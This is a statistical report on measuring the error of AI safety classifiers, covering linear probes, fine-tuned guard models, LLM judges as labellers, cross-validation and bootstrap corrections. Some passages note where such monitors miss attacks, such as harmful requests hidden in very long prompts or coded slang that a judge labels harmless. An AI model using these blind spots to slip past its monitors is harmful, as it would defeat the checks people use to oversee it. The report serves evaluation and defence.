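Cross-fitting means fitting a model on one part of the data and applying it to another. Li's *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) found that it can fail if it covers only some of the steps that use the outcomes. Li studied rules that spend a limited budget on the people expected to benefit most, such as customers who might stay if they get a discount. An organisation can estimate the value of such a rule from past records by combining a model's predictions with the observed outcomes, each weighted by the inverse of the probability of the action taken.

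When Li cross-fitted the outcome model but chose the rule using all the data, the estimate was more optimistic than with no cross-fitting. This is probably because a cross-fitted model absorbs none of the noise in a person's own outcome. If the past policy chose each action half the time, the weight is 2, so with cross-fitting that noise enters the estimate with a weight of 2. A model fitted to the same outcome might absorb 20% of the noise, and the noise would then enter with a weight of 0.2 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8.

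Also splitting the data used to fit the rule reduced the bias by 58–92% in eight settings with known effects. But the estimate then describes rules fitted to parts of the data, while the organisation would deploy the rule fitted to all of it.

A developer makes a similar mistake by using all the labels to choose 50 of 5,000 word counts for a filter and then cross-fitting only the ridge coefficients. Some optimism remains because the scored items helped to choose the features. There is less reason to expect cross-fitting to increase that optimism, because a filter's error rate involves no weights of this kind.

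Even a complete split of the data can fail if a regularised model does the scoring. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, construct a ridge regression example in which one model chooses the decisions, another fitted to separate data scores them, and the estimated benefit is still far too high. Ridge regression shrinks both models in the same direction where data are sparse, so both can overestimate the benefit of the same decision. In their simulation of matching refugees to cities, where no assignment could beat a random one, a published evaluation method estimated employment gains of around 60%.

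Bastani and colleagues deal with outcomes that nobody can observe, such as whether a refugee would have found work in another city. A filter's developer usually doesn't have this problem, because an annotator can label a prompt whether or not the filter flagged it. The problem can still arise if the developer replaces the annotator with another model.

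## Fine-tuned networks and labels made by other models

The trace formula for ridge regression assumes a linear fit on features that don't depend on the labels. Few current safety classifiers meet this description exactly, but some come much closer than others, depending mainly on how much of the classifier is trained on the safety labels.

### From linear probes to fine-tuned guards

The linear probe is the method most similar to ridge regression. A developer runs each prompt through a language model, records the activations (the numbers the model computes internally) at one layer, and fits one coefficient per activation. The language model's weights stay fixed, so the labels affect only the coefficients.

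Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared linear probes with more elaborate ones for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They minimised log loss with 1,000 passes over the training data and saw "zero or mild overfitting" on validation sets. They trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. They also set the threshold on validation data, then tested on prompts from deliberately different sources. The linear probe, trained only on short prompts, missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. A covariance penalty computed on the training prompts would not have predicted the high error on long prompts.

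*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also found that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

A larger classification head on a frozen model is further from ridge regression than a linear probe is, because it computes new features from the activations and learns those features from the safety labels. The heads in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) use activations from the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Each has 12.6 million parameters, whereas a linear probe on the same layer would need about 4,100. They reached an F1 of 99% on WildJailbreak, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0.

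SIREN, a guard described in *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), also leaves the language model frozen but uses the labels several times. Jiao and colleagues first fit a logistic probe to each layer with a lasso-type penalty, with its strength chosen by grid search. They keep the activations with the largest coefficients, weight each layer by its probe's F1 on validation data, and fit a small network to the result. For a language model with 4 billion parameters, SIREN has 14 million trained parameters. Its average F1 on seven benchmarks was 86.7%, compared with 83.4% for a guard made by fine-tuning the same model. Some of that lead may come from the training data, because Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on the training splits of all seven benchmarks.

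With fine-tuning, the labels also change the language model's own computations. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* introduces LR-Guard, which adds small trainable matrices (LoRA adapters) to the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Its developers keep the matrices small (rank 16), randomly switch off 5% of their inputs during training, and stop after three passes over the data. These choices all restrain the fit, as λ does in ridge regression, but none of them gives a hat matrix. On the ToxicChat test set, LR-Guard had an F1 of 83.7% after training on ToxicChat, and 70.4% and 69.3% after training on two other datasets.

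### What the ridge theory covers

A linear probe fitted with squared error and a fixed λ is a ridge regression on activations. The hat matrix, the trace formula and the leverage-weighted version for unequal noise therefore all apply, with the same limits. The layer is another setting that the developer must choose without looking at the labels.

A probe's inputs change when the developer updates the language model underneath it, even if users type the same prompts. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts rotated by up to 35° between a base model and its successors. The old probe still ranked prompts about as well as before, but a penalty computed from the old activations applies to inputs that the probe no longer receives.

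Most probes use log loss instead of squared error, which makes them penalised logistic regressions. The developer minimises

Σ log loss + (λ/2) Σ βⱼ²

The solution is no longer a weighted sum of the labels, but it behaves like one for small changes. Let p̂ᵢ be the fitted probability for prompt i, let wᵢ = p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ), and let W be the diagonal matrix of these weights. At the minimum, the coefficients satisfy Xᵀ(y − p̂) = λβ. Differentiating this shows that a small change in label i moves the log-odds of prompt i by gᵢ times as much, where

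gᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀWX + λI)⁻¹xᵢ

For deviance, which is twice the log loss, Efron's identity involves the covariance between each label and its log-odds. If vᵢ is the variance of label i, the optimism is therefore roughly (2/n) Σ vᵢgᵢ. When the fitted probabilities are about right, vᵢ is close to wᵢ, and the sum becomes a trace:

optimism in deviance ≈ (2/n) · trace[(XᵀWX + λI)⁻¹XᵀWX]

This needs no separate estimate of σ², because the variance of a 0/1 label follows from its probability. When λ = 0, the trace equals the number of coefficients, which gives Akaike's criterion.

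The approximation is good when λ is large and poor when the probe nearly memorises its labels, because changing a label from 0 to 1 is not a small change. For example, suppose the probe has no intercept and a prompt has a single feature, equal to 1, that no other prompt has. With λ = 1, changing the prompt's label moves its log-odds by 0.80, and gᵢ is 0.81. With λ = 0.01, the log-odds move from −3.36 to 3.36, a change of 6.7, but gᵢ is 23.5.

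For miss and false-alarm rates, the developer would still need label flipping or the parametric bootstrap. Both are practical for probes, because the developer can compute the activations once and store them. SIREN takes about 6 GPU hours to train on a model with 4 billion parameters, so 200 bootstrap repetitions would take at most 1,200 GPU hours. Fine-tuning a whole language model 200 times would take far more compute.

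### When the labels shape the features

Suppose the developer fine-tunes a network and then looks only at its last layer, which is often linear. Given the features in that layer, it is possible to compute a hat matrix and its trace. But the features would have been different with different labels, so H depends on y, and the derivative of a prediction with respect to its own label has an extra part:

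∂ŷᵢ/∂yᵢ = hᵢ + Σ yₖ · ∂Hᵢₖ/∂yᵢ

where the sum runs over all training prompts k. The trace includes only the first term. The same thing happened when the developer tuned λ on the labels, but a network has much more freedom to adapt its features than a single λ has.

The trace formula can greatly underestimate the penalty for a fine-tuned network. Suppose, as an extreme case, that fine-tuning on 200 prompts produces a feature that is 1 for every training prompt labelled harmful and 0 for the rest. A least-squares fit on this one feature, with an intercept, reproduces all the labels. Its hat matrix has a trace of 2, so with a noise variance of 0.09 the trace formula gives a penalty of 2 × 0.09 × 2/200 = 0.0018. The correct penalty is 0.18, a hundred times as large, because every prediction equals its own noisy label.

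Selecting features has a milder effect of the same kind. In one of SIREN's settings, Jiao and colleagues selected 571 of 32,706 activations. If the activations were independent of one another and unrelated to the labels, choosing only the best one would use about 18 degrees of freedom, while the trace would be one. Real activations are correlated and many do carry a signal, so the figure of 18 doesn't apply directly to SIREN, but it shows why counting only the selected activations can be misleading.

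Analysing a linear last layer on its own can still be useful for other purposes. *Beyond Red-Teaming* does this for its guardrails and finds the lowest score in a whole region of activations by checking one point. This works because the classifier is already trained. The covariance penalty, however, depends on how the classifier would have differed if it had been trained on other labels, so it matters whether the rest of the network was free to change during training.

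### Networks and their kernels

A whole network has an approximate hat matrix if training moves its weights only slightly. The network's output is then nearly a linear function of the weight changes, and fitting it is close to kernel ridge regression with the neural tangent kernel as the measure of similarity. This kernel depends on the starting weights and not on the labels, so the trace of the hat matrix would give the effective degrees of freedom.

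Luo and Zhu compared a small network with this kernel method in simulations where the average label, as a function of the input, ranged from a bent line (zero on one side, rising on the other) to a straight line. They fitted straight-line, bent-line, ridge and kernel models, and a three-layer network with 50 hidden units, to 1,000 examples each. They then measured each model's optimism on new inputs.

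The network's optimism was close to that of whichever simple model had the right shape. The kernel method did better than a simple model of the wrong shape, but its optimism was higher than the network's, except where the average label was flat. The network was also more sensitive to noise than the linear and kernel models. Its optimism rose with the noise, even after division by the noise variance.

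On a real dataset the order was reversed. Luo and Zhu fitted the models to 442 patients with diabetes, using ten measurements per patient, and estimated optimism by repeatedly splitting the data. As training went on, the network's optimism grew well beyond the kernel method's, which levelled off. The linear model's optimism stayed near zero, and ridge regression's fell between the linear model's and the network's. The ridge result is odd, because a small ridge penalty should slightly reduce the optimism of a linear fit. It may reflect differences in how they fitted the two models.

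So the kernel's optimism was higher than the network's in one experiment and lower in the other, which means it can't be used even as an upper or lower limit. A large pre-trained model's weights may change less during fine-tuning than those of a small network trained from scratch, which would make the kernel a better approximation, but these experiments don't test that. They also use squared error on numerical outcomes, and Luo and Zhu leave classification to future work.

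The diabetes experiment also shows why the number of parameters is a poor substitute for a trace. The network's optimism depended on how long it was trained, even though its number of parameters stayed the same.

### The interpolation problem

A flexible network trained for long enough can fit every training label, including the wrong ones. Statisticians call such a model an interpolator. Like the lookup table, every interpolator has n effective degrees of freedom and a corrected error of 2σ², or 0.18 when σ² = 0.09.

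The corrected error is much lower than the lookup table's new-input error of 0.50. But Patil and colleagues point out that a good interpolator's error on new inputs can approach the noise level, here 0.09, as the training set grows, because it fits each noisy label only in a tiny region around its prompt and follows the true pattern elsewhere. The corrected error would then be twice the new-input error. For a model that has memorised its labels, the covariance penalty can therefore be far too small or too large, and you can't tell which from the training error or the penalty.

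Patil and colleagues propose another way of counting degrees of freedom, based on new inputs. They keep the comparison with least squares that underlies the classical number, but match new-input optimism instead of same-input optimism. For normally distributed features and a correct linear model, least squares has a new-input optimism of

σ² · [d/n + d/(n − d − 1)]

A model's new-input degrees of freedom are the value of d at which least squares has the same new-input optimism as the model. They always lie between 0 and n − 1, because the optimism of least squares grows without limit as d approaches n − 1.

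For the lookup table with 100 prompts, the optimism is 0.50, or 5.6 times the noise variance, which corresponds to about 82 degrees of freedom. An interpolator with a new-input error of 0.10 would have about 41. Even a perfect interpolator, with an error of 0.09, would have about 38, because it fits all the noise in its training labels. The classical count of degrees of freedom is 100 for all three.

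### Two counts for ridge regression

Patil and colleagues define two versions. The "emergent" version uses the model's optimism on the actual data, including any bias. The "intrinsic" version measures how closely the same method follows pure noise when fitted to it. For ridge regression with a fixed λ, the intrinsic number falls steadily to zero as λ grows. The emergent number is never smaller than the intrinsic one, because ridge regression's excess bias is never negative.

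They also derive approximations for data with many features and many examples. Ridge regression on a finite training set then behaves partly like ridge regression with unlimited data and a larger penalty strength, μ. The classical degrees of freedom are about n(1 − λ/μ), with λ and μ on the same scale. When there are more features than examples, μ stays above zero even if λ is zero. The interpolator with the smallest coefficients, which ridge regression approaches as λ shrinks to zero, is therefore still regularised on new inputs.

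For 100 examples with uncorrelated features, a correct linear model, a noise variance of 0.09 and average labels with a variance of 0.16, these formulas give approximately the following values.

| Features | Classical | Intrinsic | Emergent | New-input error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 100 | 59 | 69 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41 | 67 | 0.24 |

The models in the last two rows both interpolate the training data, so the classical count is the same for both. The intrinsic count falls from 59 to 41 because the larger model spreads the noise over many more coefficients, which makes the noise less harmful on new inputs. But the larger model also spreads the signal. Predicting the overall average for every prompt would give an error of 0.25, so the 1,000-feature model is barely better than no model, and the 200-feature model is slightly worse. The emergent count hardly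 falls because it includes this loss of signal through the bias.

Neither version of the degrees of freedom supplies a missing error rate. To calculate the emergent version for a real model, Patil and colleagues first estimate the model's error on new inputs, for instance by cross-validation, and subtract the training error. They also need the noise variance, and suggest using the error of the best available model in its place. They then solve for d, the degrees of freedom. A developer who has done this already has the error rate to publish, and the degrees of freedom add a description of the model's complexity.

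For a fine-tuned guard, this leaves methods that refit the model or score it on other data. (Wild refitting, which refits a model to labels with randomly altered residuals, is a recent example of the first kind.)

### When a language model supplies the labels

The report so far has treated the labels as human judgements. Many developers now get them from another language model, usually called a judge, because it can label far more data than people can.

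Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters entirely on labels from a judge model. The probe reads a frozen language model's activations at every token and keeps a running memory of the conversation. The judge divided each conversation into chunks and answered a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk. When an answer was uncertain, the judge answered more specific questions or followed both possible answers. A chunk got a label only if all the resulting paths led to the same verdict. The training set contained more than a million labelled chunks. Alfano and colleagues kept related conversations in the same split and set the thresholds on validation data, so they avoided scoring the probe on its own training examples.

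The probe caught 93.1% of the test-set chunks that the judge labelled harmful, at a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of benign conversations. Chunks that the judge couldn't label are excluded from this rate, although they are probably among the hardest. Suppose that one harmful chunk in ten went unlabelled and that the probe would catch 60% of those. Its overall detection rate would be 0.9 × 93.1% + 0.1 × 60%, or 89.8%.

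The same test set also favours the probe in comparisons with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model given written instructions, because only the probe had learned from this judge's labels. Kimi K3 caught 72.7% of the harmful chunks. On CyberSecEval, a benchmark with labels from another source, the probe caught 78.7% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of benign ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. CyberSecEval contains isolated requests rather than long sessions, so the smaller gap may reflect the type of input as well as the source of the labels.

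### What the penalty estimates with a judge

When a judge labels the training prompts, the covariance penalty estimates how much the classifier's error would rise if the judge labelled the same prompts again. A judge that always gives the same answer to the same prompt has no label noise, so the penalty is zero, as it is for the exact labels of a written policy, even though the judge's labels can be wrong. If the judge's answers vary from run to run, the penalty covers only that variation, and any mistake the judge makes every time counts as the right answer.

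Such mistakes can make a classifier look much better than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 harmful prompts use coded slang and the judge labels all 20 harmless. A classifier fitted to the judge's labels learns to let those 20 through and also misses 8 of the other 80. Its miss rate is 8/80, or 10%, when scored against the judge's labels, but 28/100, or 28%, when scored against labels from a person who knows the slang.

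A judge's mistakes can also make a classifier look worse, if the classifier doesn't share them. Suppose the judge correctly labels all 100 harmful prompts but also labels 45 of 900 harmless ones as harmful, roughly at random. A classifier that gets every prompt right would appear to miss 45 of 145 harmful prompts, or 31%. The error rate measured against a judge can therefore be higher or lower than the true one.

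Some guards combine both kinds of label. LR-Guard learns from the labels in its dataset and from the label probabilities of a frozen teacher model, but it uses the teacher's probabilities only for prompts where the teacher agrees with the dataset. Changing a prompt's dataset label can therefore also change whether the teacher's probabilities are used for that prompt. A covariance calculation has to repeat the agreement check in every refit, even though the teacher's output never changes.

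### Correcting the judge with human labels

A small sample with human labels can correct part of the judge's bias. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates two rates on items that both humans and the judge have assessed. Applied to a filter's decisions, the sensitivity q₁ is the share of correct decisions that the judge accepts as correct, and the specificity q₀ is the share of wrong decisions that it rejects. If θ is the true share of correct decisions, the judge accepts a share

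a = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (a + q₀ − 1)/(q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of a filter's decisions, which suggests an error rate of 10%. If q₁ is 0.95 and q₀ is 0.80, the corrected error rate is 6.7%. If the judge shares many of the filter's mistakes, q₀ will be lower, and at q₀ = 0.50 the corrected rate is 11.1%.

The correction is sensitive to q₀, which can be estimated only from wrong decisions. A human-labelled sample of 200 decisions might contain 20 wrong ones. An estimate of 0.50 from 20 cases has a standard error of about 0.11, and changing q₀ by that amount in either direction gives corrected error rates from about 9% to 15%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small calibration sets can make corrected estimates and their confidence intervals unstable. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*,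 reports based on LLM judges usually give a single number with no interval.

The two rates also depend on the filter and the kind of prompt. A judge may reject most of one filter's mistakes and accept most of another's, so a developer who calibrates the judge on one filter and uses the result to compare several can rank them wrongly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* identifies this as the main risk of shared calibration. It adds that a mismatch between the calibration items and the test items can introduce bias that the paper's diagnostics would not detect.

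*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) addresses part of this problem by using human preference labels to calibrate the judge separately for different groups of items. That could help if a judge is reliable on plain requests but not on slang. It may not help with groups missing from the calibration data, and any faults in the human labels carry over into the result.

If a developer fitted the filter only to a judge's labels, a simpler check is to have people label a random sample of the training prompts and compare those labels with the filter's decisions. As with second labels from human annotators, this estimates the same-input error without a covariance penalty, and it counts the mistakes that the filter learned from the judge. With 300 prompts and an error rate of 10%, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points.

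## Cross-validation, the bootstrap and fresh data as alternatives

A fine-tuned guard has no usable hat matrix, so its developer can't correct the training error with a formula. The developer can instead refit the guard on altered versions of its training data, or score it on data it has never seen. Both methods also work for ridge regression, where one form of refitting takes almost no extra computation.

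### Leaving examples out

In K-fold cross-validation, the developer splits the labelled examples at random into K equal parts, called folds. They fit the filter to all folds but one, score it on the fold they left out, and repeat this until each fold has been left out once. The estimate is the average error over all examples. When each fold contains a single example, the method is called leave-one-out cross-validation.

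The left-out examples have new inputs as well as new labels, so cross-validation estimates new-input error. For the lookup table, it correctly gives about 50%, because a left-out prompt is never on the stored list.

The cross-validation estimate tends to be slightly too high, because each model is fitted to fewer examples than the final one. In the example with 200 prompts and 50 features, the new-input error of least squares was 0.1202 for normally distributed features. It would be 0.1249 if the model were fitted to 180 prompts, as with ten folds, and 0.1818 if it were fitted to 100, as with two folds.

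Ridge regression with a fixed λ needs no refitting at all. Leave out prompt i, refit, and let s be the new model's score for that prompt. Now put the prompt back with s as its label. The model already matches this label exactly, so the prompt adds nothing to its cost, and it can't lower the cost of any other model. The fit therefore stays the same. Changing the label from s to the real label yᵢ moves the score by the leverage times the change, which gives

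ŷᵢ = s + hᵢ(yᵢ − s)

and therefore

yᵢ − s = (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/(1 − hᵢ)

The leave-one-out error is the ordinary residual divided by one minus the leverage. The same equation gives the left-out score, s = (ŷᵢ − hᵢyᵢ)/(1 − hᵢ), which the developer can compare with the threshold to count misses and false alarms. With a leverage of 0.125 and a threshold of 0.5, a harmful training prompt that scored 0.55 has a left-out score of 0.486, so it counts as a miss. Unlike label flipping, this method doesn't require estimating how noisy each label is.

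Generalised cross-validation replaces each leverage with the average, df/n, so it needs only the training error:

training error / (1 − df/n)²

For least squares in the example, this is 0.0675/0.75² = 0.1200, close to the new-input error of 0.1202. Mallows's correction gives 0.1125, the error on the same inputs.

Averaging the leverages makes generalised cross-validation inaccurate when some labels are noisier than others. In the earlier model that predicts the average label in each of two groups, with 20 contested prompts and 180 clear ones, the training error averages 0.0326 and the same-input error 0.0352. Leave-one-out averages 0.0353, but generalised cross-validation averages only 0.0333, so it removes about a quarter of the optimism. Ordinary cross-validation handles unequal noise without modelling it, because it scores each prediction against a real label with its own noise.

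### Near duplicates and shared annotators

Cross-validation assumes that the left-out examples are independent of the rest. Suppose the lookup table's training set contains every prompt twice, with separately drawn labels. When the developer leaves out one copy, the table usually still has the other, so leave-one-out gives an error of 18%, which is an estimate of same-input error, instead of 50%. If the two copies of each prompt carry the same label, the estimate is zero.

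The remedy is to assign prompts to folds in groups, so that all copies, paraphrases and translations of a prompt stay in the same fold. A developer could group Akhi's prompts, which came from 12 templates and 48 documents, by template or by document. Grouping by template estimates the error on new templates, which is too pessimistic if most users will keep sending the same kinds of prompts. The developer also has to find the duplicates first, and text matching misses many paraphrases.

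An annotator who labels many items creates the same kind of dependence. In the earlier example, one person from a pool of strict and lenient annotators labelled all 20 contested prompts. Leave-one-out estimates the squared error on these prompts at 0.17, but the error against other annotators' labels is 0.35. The estimate is too low because the same person, whether strict or lenient, gave both the left-out label and the other 19. If ten annotators had shared the labelling, the developer could leave out one annotator's prompts at a time, but no choice of folds would help when a single annotator labelled them all.

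Cross-validation has another limitation for a fine-tuned guard, because the developer repeats the fine-tuning but not the pre-training. If a left-out prompt was in the base model's web pre-training data, every refit starts from a model already trained on it.

### Tuning inside the folds

If the developer tries 20 values of λ and reports the lowest cross-validated error, that estimate is too optimistic. Nesting one cross-validation inside another avoids this. For each outer fold, the developer chooses λ by cross-validation on the remaining data, refits the classifier with that λ, and scores it on the outer fold. The developer also needs to choose the threshold, features and checkpoint using only the remaining data.

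In nested cross-validation, tuning may select different values of λ in different outer folds. This is not a problem, because the error estimate applies to the whole procedure of tuning and fitting. With ten folds at both levels and 20 values of λ, nested cross-validation requires 10 × (10 × 20 + 1) = 2,010 fits.

### The average filter and the actual one

A developer usually wants to know the error of the filter they are about to release, but cross-validation mostly estimates the average error of the filters that the same method would produce from other training sets of the same size. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) proved this in *Cross-validation* for least squares with normally distributed noise of constant variance.

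Adding any weighted sum of the features to the labels changes the fitted coefficients but not the residuals, and the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals. Under their assumptions, the residuals are independent of the fitted coefficients, which determine the filter's true error. Given the inputs, the estimate therefore contains no information about whether this particular fit turned out well or badly. A developer who labelled the same prompts again and cross-validated on the new labels would learn as much about the old filter as from cross-validating on the original labels.

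The result also covers Mallows's correction and the bootstrap. Efron had seen the effect in simulations with the 200 transplant patients described earlier, where the cross-validation estimate tended to fall as the true error rose. He wrote in *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* that the literature had no explanation for this. For regularised fits, Bates and colleagues found that the estimate does follow the error of the actual filter, but only weakly. The distinction matters less when there are many examples for each feature, because all such filters then have nearly the same error.

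### Why the usual intervals are too narrow

The usual 90% interval around a cross-validation estimate extends 1.645 standard errors to either side, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the n individual errors divided by √n. This formula assumes that the errors are independent, which they aren't, because each example also helps to fit the models that score other examples.

Bates and colleagues simulated a case with 90 examples and 1,000 features, only four of which carried any signal. They fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty of fixed strength. The 90% intervals should have missed the true error 10% of the time, but missed it 31% of the time. The usual formula had underestimated the variance by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

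No formula can fully repair this from a single run, since an earlier proof showed that one run of cross-validation allows no unbiased estimate of its own variance. Bates and colleagues therefore measure how far cross-validation misses. They set aside one fold, run cross-validation on the rest, and compare the resulting estimate with the error on the fold they set aside. The squared difference includes the sampling noise of that fold, which they estimate and subtract. They average the result over many random splits. (They call this nested cross-validation as well, but its purpose is to find the width of the interval, and λ stays fixed.)

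| Setting | Usual interval misses | Nested interval misses | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 100 examples, 20 features | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Lasso, 90 examples, 1,000 features | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| Lasso, 200 examples, 1,000 features | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |

The target in every row is 10%, for the error of the filter actually fitted. The lasso rows come from a separate set of simulations, which is why the second lasso row shows 28% instead of 31%. These datasets are small, and for least squares with 20 features the usual intervals became adequate at about 400 examples. They may also be adequate for a guard fitted to 100,000 prompts, unless the prompts come from a few hundred templates.

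### When the covariance penalty is more accurate

Cross-validation makes few assumptions, but as a result its estimates vary more than the covariance penalty's. In Efron's transplant simulation, its estimates typically missed the true total error by 48.8, compared with 34.8 for the covariance penalty.

Efron's comparison gave the penalty two advantages. The penalty had the right kind of model for generating its artificial labels, and Efron measured each method's distance from same-input error, which only the penalty estimates. The penalty is more accurate if we believe its model, but cross-validation remains nearly unbiased for new-input error even if the model is wrong. Efron attributes cross-validation's popularity to this robustness.

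Trusting the model may be reasonable for a ridge filter with a few features and a well-understood source of label noise. This is harder to justify for a language model fine-tuned on labels from several annotators and a judge.

### Harrell's correction and the .632 rules

The nonparametric bootstrap draws whole examples, each with its own label. Medical researchers often use the version that Frank Harrell and colleagues published in 1996. For an error rate it works as follows:

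1. Fit the filter to all n examples and record its training error.
2. Draw n examples at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Refit the filter to this bootstrap sample, repeating every tuning step.
4. Score the refitted filter on the bootstrap sample and on the original n examples. The second error minus the first is one estimate of the optimism.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few hundred times, average the estimates, and add the average to the training error.

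Each example keeps its own label and noise, so unequal noise needs no special treatment. If the developer chooses λ in step 3 by cross-validation within a bootstrap sample, copies of one example can land in different folds. The chosen λ will be too small unless all copies of an example are kept in the same fold.

Step 4 is the weak point because a bootstrap sample contains about 63.2% of the original examples, so most of the data standing in for fresh data was already used for fitting. The lookup table, for example, makes no errors on the bootstrap sample or on the 63.2% of the original prompts in it, and it is wrong on half of the other 36.8%. Harrell's correction therefore gives 18.4%, although the new-input error is 50%. That 18.4% is close to the same-input error of 18% only by coincidence. For any filter that reproduces all its training labels, the corrected error is only about 37% of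 the error on left-out examples.

Efron's .632 rule uses the left-out examples directly. Let E₀ be the average error of the refitted filters on examples missing from their bootstrap samples. The estimate is

0.368 × training error + 0.632 × E₀

For the lookup table, the rule gives 31.6%, which is still too low. In the transplant simulation, where nothing was memorised, the rule did better than cross-validation, and its estimates were typically 40.7 away from the true error.

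Efron and Robert Tibshirani designed the .632+ rule in 1997 for models that overfit heavily. It compares the filter with one whose predictions have no relation to the labels. Let γ be the error that results from pairing the filter's predictions with the labels at random. The relative overfitting rate is

R = (E₀ − training error)/(γ − training error)

and the weight on E₀ becomes

w = 0.632/(1 − 0.368R)

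with 1 − w on the training error. When there is no overfitting, R is 0 and the rule is the same as .632. For the lookup table, E₀ and γ are both 0.5, so R and w are 1 and the estimate is 50%, as it should be. A developer whose guard has almost no training errors should therefore use .632+ or cross-validation instead of Harrell's correction.

### Intervals after the bootstrap

A corrected error rate also needs a confidence interval. A common method, the two-stage bootstrap, recomputes the corrected estimate in each of many bootstrap samples and bases the interval on the spread of the results. In *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models*, Takano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) proved that, to a first approximation, this spread describes uncertainty about the average model over repeated development. That is the wrong quantity for judging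 the final model, so they developed methods that describe uncertainty about the final model instead.

The simpler of the two methods needs no model fits beyond those for Harrell's correction, because each bootstrap sample has already given one estimate of the optimism. The developer adds each estimate separately to the training error and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The more exact method repeats Harrell's whole correction inside every bootstrap sample.

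Takano and colleagues applied both to records of 2,188 heart attack patients, 135 of whom died within 30 days. For a model with 17 predictors, the probability that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived was 0.832 on the training data and 0.811 after correction. The simple interval was 0.777 to 0.845, the exact interval was 0.776 to 0.848, and the two-stage interval was similar, at 0.783 to 0.856.

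The methods differed far more on the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too cautious. The corrected slope was 0.901. The two-stage interval, 0.877 to 0.924, excluded 1 and so appeared to show that the predictions were too extreme, but the exact interval, 0.755 to 1.053, included 1. In simulations with 40 deaths per predictor, 95% two-stage intervals contained the final model's true calibration values only about 15–20% of the time, compared with 93.3–95.5% for the exact intervals for slope and intercept.

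This is consistent with Bates and colleagues, because a wide enough interval can contain the error of one particular model even if the interval's midpoint doesn't vary with that error.

The simple interval can be too narrow when data are scarce. With one death per predictor, the simple interval for the ranking probability was 77% as wide as the exact one, compared with 97% at 40 deaths per predictor. Takano and colleagues studied only unpenalised logistic regression with a fixed set of predictors, and they warn that penalties, tuning and variable selection may change the theory. They also didn't test miss rates or false-alarm rates, so these intervals are a reasonable but unproven guess for a tuned ridge filter.

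### Wild refitting

A developer who can afford only a few refits may consider wild refitting, which Wainwright (2025) introduced in *Wild refitting for black box prediction*. It has three steps:

1. Compute the residuals, the differences between the labels and the filter's scores. (Another model's scores may replace the filter's here.)
2. Give each residual a random sign, multiply it by a chosen noise scale ρ, and add it to the filter's score for that input. These sums are the new labels.
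3. Refit the filter to the new labels.

The developer knows exactly what noise is in the new labels, so they can measure how much of it the refitted filter follows. If rᵢ is the residual, εᵢ the random sign, and ŷᵢ and ŷᵢ* the scores before and after refitting, the "wild optimism" is

(1/n) Σ εᵢrᵢ(ŷᵢ* − ŷᵢ)

Wainwright uses it to bound the filter's excess risk, the average squared distance between its scores and the average labels at the training inputs. This is same-input error without the label noise. Unlike results from most of the other methods, the bound applies to the actual filter instead of an average one.

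For ridge regression with a fixed λ, a short calculation connects it to the covariance penalty. Averaged over the random signs, twice the wild optimism is

(2ρ/n) Σ hᵢrᵢ²

The wild optimism is the leverage-weighted penalty for unequal noise, with ρrᵢ² in place of each label's variance. Noisy items keep their large residuals, so the method allows for unequal noise without a model of it. However, squared residuals can understate the label variance. For the contested prompts with a leverage of 0.4, they averaged between 0.09 and 0.15 instead of 0.25, so ρ would have to be between 1.7 and 2.8 to correct this. If a filter has memorised its labels, all its residuals are zero and so is the wild optimism. The developer then has to take the residuals from another model.

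Wainwright proves that, if ρ is large enough, the wild optimism is with high probability at least as large as the true optimism, apart from two error terms. The required ρ depends on how far the fit is from the one noiseless labels would give. The developer doesn't know this distance but can bound it by refitting at several values of ρ. In experiments on motion capture and image denoising, scales of 1.15 to 1.2 worked well for choosing tuning parameters. The proof covers fits constrained by a fixed limit, such as ridge regression with a cap on the size of its coefficients, but not yet the usual form with an added penalty λ.

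It also assumes symmetric noise, which 0/1 labels rarely have. If a prompt has a 10% chance of being labelled harmful, the noise is +0.9 one time in ten and −0.1 otherwise. Wainwright notes that without symmetry the bound still holds but is looser by a factor of two.

Three later papers extend the method towards classification or larger models:

- Hu and Simchi-Levi (2025), in *Perturbing the Derivative*, cover a wider class of error measures, including one for predicted probabilities that stay away from 0 and 1. They still assume symmetric noise.
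- A second paper titled *Perturbing the Derivative* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2025) drops that assumption by refitting twice, with opposite signs, and covers log loss with clipped probabilities. Its bound grows with the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature of the loss. If the probabilities stay between 5% and 95%, that ratio is 0.25/0.0475, or about 5.3.
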